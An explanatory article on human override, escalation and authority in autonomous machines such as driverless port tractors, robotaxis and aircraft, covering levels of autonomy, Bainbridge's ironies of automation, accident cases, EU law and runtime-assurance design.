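# Human Override and Escalation in Autonomous Systems

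## What override and escalation mean

Human override occurs when a person's decision prevails over that of an autonomous system, such as a driverless vehicle, a drone or a mobile robot. Escalation occurs when the system, or a junior person working with it, passes a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. Much of the vocabulary comes from 1970s research on undersea vehicles, and the best-known argument about what goes wrong comes from a 1983 paper on process plants. The practical questions have changed little since then: who may interrupt the machine, when it must call somebody, and how anyone can tell afterwards who was in control.

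### A car that parks itself

An intervention is any human act that changes what an autonomous system is doing, from a piece of advice to a full stop. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a driver who picks a parking space, starts the automatic parking manoeuvre and leaves the steering to the car. When a group of preschoolers approaches, she intervenes by pausing the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she can take the wheel and park it herself, make the car change direction further from the tree for this manoeuvre only, or stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors register her as an obstacle.

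Herrmann uses "override" only for temporary changes, after which the automation resumes. This excludes the emergency stop, which ends the process. That definition suits interface design, but for safety work a wider one that includes emergency stops is more useful, because a person who presses a stop button also changes what the machine does, and after an accident investigators will want to know who pressed it and why.

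An override is an intervention that prevails over the system's own decision, whether or not the system asked for it. The pause for the children is an override. If the car meets a flattened cardboard box it can't classify and sends a picture to the driver's phone with a request for instructions, that is an escalation. If she replies that the car may drive over the box, she has intervened but hasn't overridden anything, because the car had made no decision of its own. Counting overrides and escalations separately helps show how well the machines detect their own difficulties. Many overrides and few escalations suggest that people keep catching what the machines miss.

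Authority is permission, granted in advance, to make or change a given decision. A car-park attendant might have authority to stop any car on the ramp but not to move one. Authority is separate from physical ability, since a passer-by can stop a car by stepping in front of it without anyone's permission.

If the driver doesn't respond because her phone is at the bottom of her bag, the car needs a fallback, which is what it does by itself when it cannot continue and no person has taken over. A fallback is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state. In this example, the car would be stationary with the brake on and the hazard lights flashing. Stopping isn't always enough to reach that condition. A car that stops across the only exit during a fire alarm blocks the way out, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of pulling over.

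### Supervising instead of driving

The driver on the pavement is exercising what engineers call supervisory control. A computer runs the machine for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes direct control. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Intervening comes late in that list because nobody can usefully interrupt a process they haven't been watching or don't understand.

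The division of work between the person and the computer can vary a great deal. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked the possibilities on a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles. In the shortened wording now common, the scale runs roughly as follows.

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
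| 1 | None | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves each act |
| 6 | Announces an action, then waits a limited time before acting | May veto within that time |
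| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Hears about it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program selects the event for reporting | May never hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

On this scale, a person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act until that person approves, as at level 5. A person is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and may interrupt, as at level 6, or at level 7 if there is still time to halt an action under way. Inattention therefore delays the work when the person is in the loop, but lets the action go ahead when the person is on the loop. Not everyone uses the terms this strictly. Herrmann describes keeping a human in the loop as preserving the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, which requires an opportunity but no approval, and he adds that even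 this may be neither possible nor desirable. A contract that uses the phrase "human in the loop" should therefore state whether the machine must wait for approval.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the parking example, the car's sensors gather the data, its software works out which shapes are obstacles, the driver chooses the space, and the car turns the wheels. A person may be able to override one stage but not another. A driver who can stop the wheels controls the last stage, but if the fault lies in the analysis, for example because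 the software has mistaken the tree's soil for tarmac, the car may well repeat the mistake as soon as she lets it resume.

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of levels of autonomy from 1978 to SAE J3016, the current industry standard for road vehicles, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. It also collects criticisms of the idea. Most concern the implication that human involvement can shrink as machine autonomy grows. Bradshaw and co-workers replied that more autonomy need not reduce the need for human control, and that it tends to create new and demanding work for operators. Shneiderman replaced the single scale with two axes, so that a system can score high on both autonomy and human control. The critics have a point about override design, because a system that gives the operator two seconds to veto an action and one that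 gives two minutes can both be level 6, although the operator's job is different in each.

The level of autonomy can also change during operation. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) distinguishes systems in which only the operator may change the level from those in which the robot's software may change it too. A trial with a physical robot revealed a conflict for control between the operator and the software. People may also refuse a level that the machine offers. Chiou and colleagues recount that after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, operators drove robots entirely by hand because the organisations involved did not trust the robots' various autonomous functions.

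### What automation leaves for people

All of this assumes that the person taking over can do something useful. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to doubt it. She was writing mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers handled normal running and operators were supposed to step in when conditions became abnormal. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, then leave them whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest parts of the job.

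Automation also deprives operators of practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and leaves the output swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the feel for how hard to act and when, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. When operators have to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

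Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. They need time to understand the plant's current state, and they do not get that time when they answer an alarm. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge thought operators could not solve the problem by watching more carefully. She cited vigilance experiments, reported by Mackworth in 1950, showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, no human can check its decisions as they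 happen, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

Escalation does not solve the problem by itself. An operator in trouble may call a more experienced colleague, but Bainbridge pointed out that a supervisor without recent practice will also struggle. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

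Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies, and some of them complicate it. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but that in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot. Automation that relieves people of work at the right moment can leave them better able to deal with trouble. Still, later researchers have mostly kept the core of the argument. Reinmund and colleagues quote Endsley's "automation conundrum", which is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and manage a manual takeover. Almost three decades after Bainbridge's paper, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked for her ironies in case studies from three fields in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*.

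### Why somebody has to design the override

If Bainbridge is even partly right, installing a stop button and naming a responsible person does little to ensure that someone can override the system effectively. The button lets the person act, but they also need a warning, an understanding of the situation and recent practice, which the button does not provide.

Aviation offers one example of how to design for human override. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, advises against more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a time and recommends regular periods of manual control. Warnings of a coming failure should give the user enough time to adjust. Two provisions are firmer, using "shall" instead of "should": failures must be unmistakable to the user, and people must be able to control the system manually and safely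 when the automation fails. The FAA adds that taking over must not depend on skills that the automation may have eroded. This rules out the common plan of relying on someone who hasn't driven for months to take over in difficult conditions.

Some failures have to be handled without a person. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if that was impossible and failure would be unacceptable, she held that the process should not be built. Human override is for slower failures, where a practised response can gain time. Even then, automation can make it harder for a person to step in, because a good controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until the trend is beyond control.

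Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators let the computer work when the load was light and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. If that holds generally, overrides will cluster when people have the least attention to spare. Herrmann argues that if users must routinely intervene, it is better to replace or reconfigure the system.

### Forty tractors in an invented port

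A hypothetical container port, with illustrative figures, makes these questions easier to discuss. It runs 40 driverless tractors, which haul containers between the quay cranes and the storage stacks at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and brake at 2.5 m/s². A tractor takes 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 seconds to stop and covers 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres in that time. Each second of delay before the brakes act adds 5 metres. If a person stands 12 metres ahead, the brakes must act within 1.4 seconds to avoid hitting them.

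Operators in a remote control room watch the fleet on screens and answer its calls. They mostly use remote assistance, where the tractor still drives, and sometimes remote driving, where the operator steers and brakes. Ground staff carry stop buttons. A shift supervisor is in charge of both groups. A ground worker who sees a tractor heading for a colleague and presses the button is making an override with no prior escalation. A tractor that halts in front of a loose tarpaulin and sends a picture to the control room is escalating, and an operator who is unsure and calls the supervisor escalates again. If nobody answers, the tractor falls back to leaving the crane lane and stopping with its brakes on.

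Nobody could supervise this fleet from inside the loop. If each tractor made one decision worth approving every ten seconds, the control room would have to handle four approvals a second. The operators are instead on the loop, and the tractors call them when needed. The fleet raises 20 escalations an hour, or one per tractor every two hours, and each takes 3 minutes to handle. That adds up to 60 minutes of work every hour, which is one person's entire working time, not counting any time spent watching the fleet. Bainbridge allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a good deal of practice, but these operators will mostly practise dealing with tarpaulins, not rare emergencies such as a brake failure on a wet quay.

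The port must first decide who may intervene, because a call for help is useless until somebody has the authority to answer it. It can then set the conditions under which a tractor must call, and write down how control passes to a person and back. Next, it can check whether the staff on shift can follow that procedure in the time they have. All these choices determine what the tractors and the control room must record, because a log can show who was in control only if the port has already defined what being in control means.

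## Deciding who may intervene

Suppose a driverless tractor at a port has stopped across the road that ambulances use. The ground worker next to it drove yard tractors by hand for ten years, but he doesn't have permission to move this one. The shift supervisor has permission, but her office has a telephone and no video. A remote operator has both video and permission but is busy with another tractor. The safety plan makes the duty manager responsible for keeping the road clear, but he is at home. The port employs everyone it needs to move the tractor, yet an ambulance has to wait because no one available has both a view of the tractor and permission to move it.

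### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Ability means having the skill and the means to act, including a view of the scene, a working link and enough time. Authority is permission granted in advance. People have control when they are changing what the machine does. Responsibility is a duty that an organisation assigns beforehand and somebody answers for afterwards.

Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The duty manager will be held responsible for a road he cannot clear, which is unfair to him. The supervisor's position is more dangerous, because she could order the tractor to reverse without seeing who is behind it. The ground worker is best placed to help but has no authority, so the port wastes his ability and tempts him to improvise. A contractor can also have control without authority, for example if a laptop can still drive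 tractors after the repair is finished. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) also treats consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility as important in designing such systems.

Permission to control a machine is separate from permission to change who controls it. An operator at a port may be allowed to drive any tractor but not to take one over from a colleague who is already driving it. If the port grants only the first permission, two operators can each believe they are in charge of the same tractor.

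An operator's ability to intervene also changes during a shift, while their authority usually doesn't. An operator whose video has frozen still has permission to drive. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, warns that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack information, time or authority. A port can partly address this by making permission conditional, for example by disabling remote driving when the video fails.

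### Six kinds of intervention

The port also has to say what each person may do, since "may intervene" covers acts that need very different knowledge.

| Intervention | Example in the port | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | An operator replies that an obstacle is a loose tarpaulin | A clear picture |
| Veto | An operator cancels a detour before it starts | Notice of the plan and time to object |
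| Pause | A ground worker holds a tractor while a colleague crosses | A view of the crossing |
| Stop | A visitor presses the red button | Sight of a danger |
| Take over | An operator steers a tractor out of the crane lane | Live video, a fast link and recent practice |
| Change the mission | The supervisor sends a tractor to another stack | Knowledge of the whole yard's work |

The tractor resumes its task after a pause once somebody releases it, but after an emergency stop, somebody has to reset it and then deliberately start it.

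IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and cuts the power only after it has halted. A category 2 stop also brakes under power but leaves the power on afterwards. Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops, because a machine that still has power could move again if its controller malfunctions.

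For a loaded tractor, category 1 is usually gentler, since the controller can brake smoothly and keep the container steady. But it relies on the controller working for another two seconds. Suppose the port adds a timer that cuts the power after three seconds, whatever the controller does. If the controller doesn't respond to the button, a tractor at 5 m/s travels 15 metres before the cut and another 5 metres while its spring-loaded brakes stop it. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a port might want category 0 wherever people work on foot.

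Anyone nearby may usually press the emergency stop button because the decision requires little knowledge. A visitor who has never seen a driverless tractor can tell that it is about to hit someone. The tractor travels 5 metres for every second spent finding an authorised person, while a needless stop delays work by only a few minutes. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to override the machine's other functions and says that resetting it must not by itself restart the machine. A port can therefore let anyone stop a machine while authorising very few people to restart it.

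*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. In the port, a button that halts all 40 tractors might leave several blocking the ambulance road, so it makes sense to reserve that button for the supervisor.

### Choosing how much authority to give

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a layer of software that sits between a robot's planner and its motors and checks each action against a set of rules. They offer five modes of human authority:

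- **Approval-required:** a person must confirm an action before it starts.
- **Approval-on-escalation:** a person confirms only the high-risk cases.
- **Interrupt-enabled:** a person may pause or stop the robot at any time.
- **Takeover-enabled:** a person may assume direct control.
- **Review-only:** a person inspects what happened afterwards.

The port needs several of these at once. It might require approval before a tractor leaves its mapped lanes, have the tractor escalate for approval when it meets an unfamiliar obstacle, and review its choice between two clear lanes only afterward. Everyone on site would keep the power to interrupt. Later review can't prevent a mistake, so the port should rely on review alone only where it can tolerate mistakes.

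Approval on escalation is riskier than it sounds because it relies on the software to detect risky cases. In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues' framework intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose while an action was under way. Results from simulated robots are weak evidence about real ones, but the gap is a reason to pair this mode with an interrupt that a person can use without waiting for the software to escalate.

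### What robotaxi companies let their remote staff do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. The replies show that companies doing similar work have different rules about who may intervene.

Waymo lets its remote staff advise its robotaxis. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and an agent answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may reject the advice. In one example from Waymo's reply, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. But Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. At the time of the reply, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

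Tesla goes further, letting its staff advise a car, change its path, nudge it a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla told the senator that an operator may take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct control starts only from a standstill, so an operating manual would have to specify which limit applies. The 10 mph cap is about 4.5 m/s, nearly the working speed of the port's tractors.

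Tesla's reason for allowing remote driving is that a car stuck in a bad place can move promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a field worker to recover it. But remote driving also adds a way for a distant person to move the car wrongly. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, argued on security grounds against allowing any remote driving, because if nobody can steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely, an intruder cannot either.

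Waymo's software also ties authority to ability. Agents can open only the tools they are certified to use, and an agent who makes a mistake is decertified immediately until retrained. The port could copy this cheaply. It prevents the common problem of someone covering for a colleague and informally acquiring that colleague's powers.

Letting a vehicle reject remote advice protects people only if the vehicle can recognise bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended.

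A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles its sensors detect, but it has much less to check a remote agent's answer against when the question is a factual one that its software can't reliably answer. An agent who may "only advise" can therefore decide what the car does, so the port should treat answering factual questions as an act that needs authority and training.

Outsiders cannot compare the safety of these practices because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

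### What the law lets supervisors and responders do

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles, makes a similar division. Such a vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres but need not watch it continuously. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it must stop in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it.

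German law gives the supervisor more authority to stop the vehicle than to direct its manoeuvres. The vehicle must deactivate when ordered to, but it must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and go to a minimal risk condition.

Police officers and firefighters need authority over vehicles they have never trained on. California deals with this mainly by letting them give orders to the manufacturer. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose requirements for driverless fleets apply from July 2026, an emergency official can send an "emergency geofencing message" that marks out an area. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. Each vehicle must also carry a two-way voice link so a responder beside it can talk to a remote human operator.

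Two minutes is reasonable for clearing a district but far too long when a car is about to drive over a fire hose. In that case, the responder depends on the car's own sensors or on the person at the other end of the voice link. As with the ambulance road, an order is useful only if it reaches somebody who can carry it out.

### Should a human always have the last word?

Many guidelines for automation hold that a human must have final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argued that whether this is right depends on the situation. For example, if a driver fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply, a computer that notices can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer detects the danger and recognises that the driver has not reacted, and the driver then responds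 in time. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to respond, so in their model it prevents at least as many crashes as a warning.

The drawback is false alarms. Suppose an operator is driving a port tractor remotely, and somebody is in the way on 10 of 10,000 occasions when the operator isn't braking. The tractor detects 95% of real dangers, correctly registers that the operator isn't braking on 98% of the 10,000 occasions, and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe occasions. The operator responds in time to 70% of warnings. These figures are illustrative.

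- Automatic braking prevents 10 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 9.3 collisions.
- Warnings prevent 9.3 × 0.7 ≈ 6.5 collisions.
- Either system acts needlessly 9,990 × 0.01 × 0.98 ≈ 98 times.

Automatic braking prevents about three more collisions than warnings do, but it replaces 98 needless warnings with 98 needless stops. This is clearly worthwhile for a slow tractor with nobody aboard, but it might not be on a motorway with a lorry close behind. A machine that brakes by itself can also wait longer for better data, whereas a late warning leaves the driver less time to react.

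It is harder to justify a computer blocking a person's action than taking an action the person failed to take. Inagaki and Sheridan considered a driver who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. Under "hard protection", the computer ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under "soft protection", the wheel stiffens but the driver can push through. In their model, hard protection prevents more collisions. But in simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well and did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Real computers make mistakes, which strengthens the case for letting the driver push through.

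#### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. About 43 seconds before they collided, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. The TCAS units on the two aircraft had coordinated, so the freighter's pilots received an instruction to descend, which they followed. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and descended too, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

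In the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the humans had final authority over the automated collision-avoidance system (TCAS), but that alone did not prevent the accident. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. The Tupolev crew had two conflicting instructions and no clear rule for which to follow; German investigators later described the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS coordinates its orders between aircraft, so they work only if both crews follow them. When the Tupolev crew did not, the other crew's correct response became dangerous.

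Aviation authorities afterwards made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule narrowed pilots' authority to disobey TCAS, although they are still physically able to because they fly the aircraft.

#### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. During a 2016 training flight, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn, and the system recovered the aircraft from its dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

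The automatic recovery system is the best case against requiring human approval for every act, because an unconscious pilot cannot approve anything. It is weaker evidence against human final authority, because a conscious pilot can override the recovery. The designers ranked avoiding a crash third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, so the system acts only when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. It takes control for a few seconds to avoid the crash, then returns it to the pilot.

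#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave its 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

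Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had formal authority to override MCAS, since they could switch off the motor it used, but they could not always use that authority effectively. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and pulling back on the control column did not stop it. The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-off switches, but then could not turn the manual trim wheel against the air loads at high speed.

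The redesign limited the authority of MCAS, which now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

#### The best reply on each side

Supporters of human final authority can fairly reply that the F-16 pilot can still cancel the system, so people keep the right to interrupt it even if it doesn't need their approval to act. They can add that a machine with a faulty sensor may be unable to detect the fault, as on the 737 MAX. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) similarly argues that automatic tools can take over much of the checking in software security, but that people should keep a last-resort power to halt a system because every check inside it may be compromised.

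The best argument against relying on a person's right to interrupt is that they may be unable to use it when it matters. They may be unconscious, misinformed or physically too weak, yet still be counted as a safeguard. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a common example, in which operators who are out of practice have to take over at the most difficult moment. People can also interrupt wrongly, as when a pilot with full authority to override the system cancels a correct recovery and crashes.

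The first argument is stronger when a human wants the machine to stop, and the second when a human wants it to move. A human should nearly always be able to halt a ground vehicle or withdraw a machine's special powers, because halting is usually safe and the person may know something the sensors do not. A machine should defer less to a human order to move into a person or an obstacle. Where a machine may overrule a person, the 737 MAX suggests limits on how forcefully and how often it can do so, and on what evidence. Aircraft need separate rules because they cannot simply stop.

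### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many safety functions and decisions about people's rights. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, an overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
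- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The duty manager at home and a supervisor with a telephone but no video would both fail this test. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision.

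These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives both dates. Road vehicles that need type approval fall largely outside the two articles, because the Act leaves them to vehicle law. A yard tractor that never leaves a port may count as machinery instead, so its operator would need legal advice on which rules apply.

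US policy on weapons is less specific about the person's role. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. Designers must ensure that an engagement stays within the time and area the commander intended, and a weapon that cannot comply must end the engagement or request further instructions.

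The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some human-supervised defences against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The reasoning is the same as for the F-16 system, although a mistake by one of these defences could kill people outside the aircraft or ship being defended.

### An authority table for the tractors

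The port can now write down who may do what. In the table below, lower numbers take precedence. The roles, speeds and rankings are illustrative.

| Precedence | Role | Permitted act | Who resolves a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone on site | Stop any tractor they can see | The supervisor, who alone may authorise a restart |
| 2 | The tractor's collision braking | Brake, and nothing else | The supervisor, who may suspend it for one movement at up to 0.5 m/s with a ground worker watching |
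| 3 | Trained ground staff | Pause a tractor, and release their own pause | The supervisor, after speaking to whoever set the pause |
| 4 | Fire, police or ambulance commander | Order an area cleared or closed | The commander, on priorities inside the area; the supervisor, on how the tractors comply |
| 5 | Shift supervisor | Change missions, assign operators, stop the whole fleet | The duty manager, with the tractors concerned at rest |
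| 6 | Remote operator | Advise, veto and pause; drive an assigned tractor at up to 2 m/s | The supervisor |
| 7 | The tractor's driving software | Drive within its operating domain, and reject unsafe advice | The remote operator, then the supervisor |

Under each of the top three rows, the tractor stays still, so anyone who wants to move it must first deal with the person or sensor holding it. The supervisor has a lot to resolve under this table, so she needs a screen showing the tractors' video and a named deputy with the same screen for when she is away from hers.

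On the ambulance road, the ambulance crew now tell the nearest ground worker, who radios the supervisor. She reassigns the remote operator from a tarpaulin problem to the blocking tractor. The ground worker checks behind the tractor and keeps a hand near the stop button. If the collision braking does not release because it has misclassified a puddle as an obstacle, the supervisor can suspend it for this one movement. At 0.5 m/s the tractor stops within 5 centimetres once the brakes act, and each second of delay adds half a metre, so the ground worker has time to correct a mistake.

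## Setting the conditions that make escalation mandatory

The authority table lists whom a tractor should call. The port must now decide when the tractor has to call them. A trigger is a condition that, when detected, starts an escalation or a fallback. If a trigger is mandatory, neither the tractor's software nor an operator may choose to ignore it. Software that has misread a scene may, for the same reason, misjudge whether it needs help, and an operator with a queue of stopped tractors has a motive to wave one through.

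### Seven classes of trigger

The examples below are illustrative. In the first row, "operating domain" means the places, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is approved for.

| What the trigger detects | Example of a measurable condition | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operating domain | A drone approved for winds up to 10 m/s measures 12 m/s | No sensor measures what changed, such as ice on the rotors |
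| A fault or lost link | A car's computer receives no valid camera frame for 0.5 seconds | A frozen camera keeps resending its last frame |
| High uncertainty | A household robot finds two plausible meanings in an instruction | The software is wrong but confident |
| An irreversible or high-consequence act | A hospital robot is about to hand over medicine | The list of such acts has a gap |
| A missed check-in | An underwater vehicle hasn't reported progress for ten minutes | A timer keeps sending the report after the mission software has crashed |
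| An unfit or absent operator | A driver hasn't looked at the road for five seconds | The driver's eyes are on the road but their attention isn't |
| A change in the system | A robot's software version differs from the approved one | Nobody registers a recalibrated sensor as a change |

Lost links and missed check-ins look alike but indicate different failures. A link monitor checks only that messages arrive. A check-in should require evidence of progress, so that it also catches a vehicle whose radio works but whose planning software has hung.

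Unlike most triggers, the one for high-consequence acts does not require anything to go wrong first. It depends on what the machine is about to do, so it still works when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

A usable trigger needs more than a threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying the assumption to monitor, the signal and how often to read it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who may confirm or resolve the event. It also advises watching for gradual decline, since repeated replanning or more frequent interventions can reveal a shrinking safety margin before anything fails. If a tractor that normally calls for help once every two hours calls three times in one hour, the port should inspect it even if each call was trivial.

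### When nobody could act in time

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 incident in which an F-16 recovered itself after its student pilot lost consciousness. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, promptly told him three times by radio to recover, but only the student could move the controls.

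For each trigger, the port should compare the time left before harm becomes unavoidable with the time a person needs to answer, understand the situation and act. If a remote operator needs 20 seconds (an illustrative figure that the port would have to test), a tractor moving at 5 m/s towards a person 12 metres ahead must brake before it calls, because it would reach them in 2.4 seconds. A tractor already stationary in front of a tarpaulin can call and wait for an answer.

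Some cases fall between these. If a tractor detects that a gate 100 metres ahead has closed, it will reach the gate in 20 seconds at full speed, but in about 100 seconds if it slows to 1 m/s. Slowing down can therefore give a person time to decide what to do in what would otherwise be an emergency.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protections on the machine itself, which must keep working when remote services fail. People are better suited to resolving ambiguity, granting permission and choosing how to recover, if they have enough time.

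### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers call this kind of automatic protection runtime assurance. One common form, the Simplex architecture, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers have verified. On a tractor, it would work like this:

1. The driving software proposes a command, such as continuing at 5 m/s.
2. A monitor reads the tractor's speed and surroundings and predicts where the command would take it before the next check.
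3. If the trusted controller could still stop the tractor safely from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the monitor blocks the command and switches to the trusted controller, which brakes in a straight line.
5. Once the tractor has stopped, it calls the control room.

The main benefit, Hobbs and colleagues explain, is that the safety mechanism doesn't become harder to check as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the check every time they change the main controller, which is useful for a fleet that gets regular software updates.

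#### Where to put the switching boundary

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while the tractor is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which that controller can keep it within the rules from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

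The tractor needs 5 metres to stop from full speed, so 5 metres from a stationary obstacle is the edge of its recoverable states. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act. If the port sets the switching boundary at exactly 5 metres, the tractor may cross it just after a check and travel another 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 metres before it starts braking. It then has only 3.5 of the 5 metres it needs to stop and hits the obstacle at √(5² − 2 × 2.5 × 3.5) ≈ 2.7 m/s.

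The boundary must therefore be inside the set of recoverable states, at least 6.5 metres (5 + 1.5) from the obstacle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of each time step.

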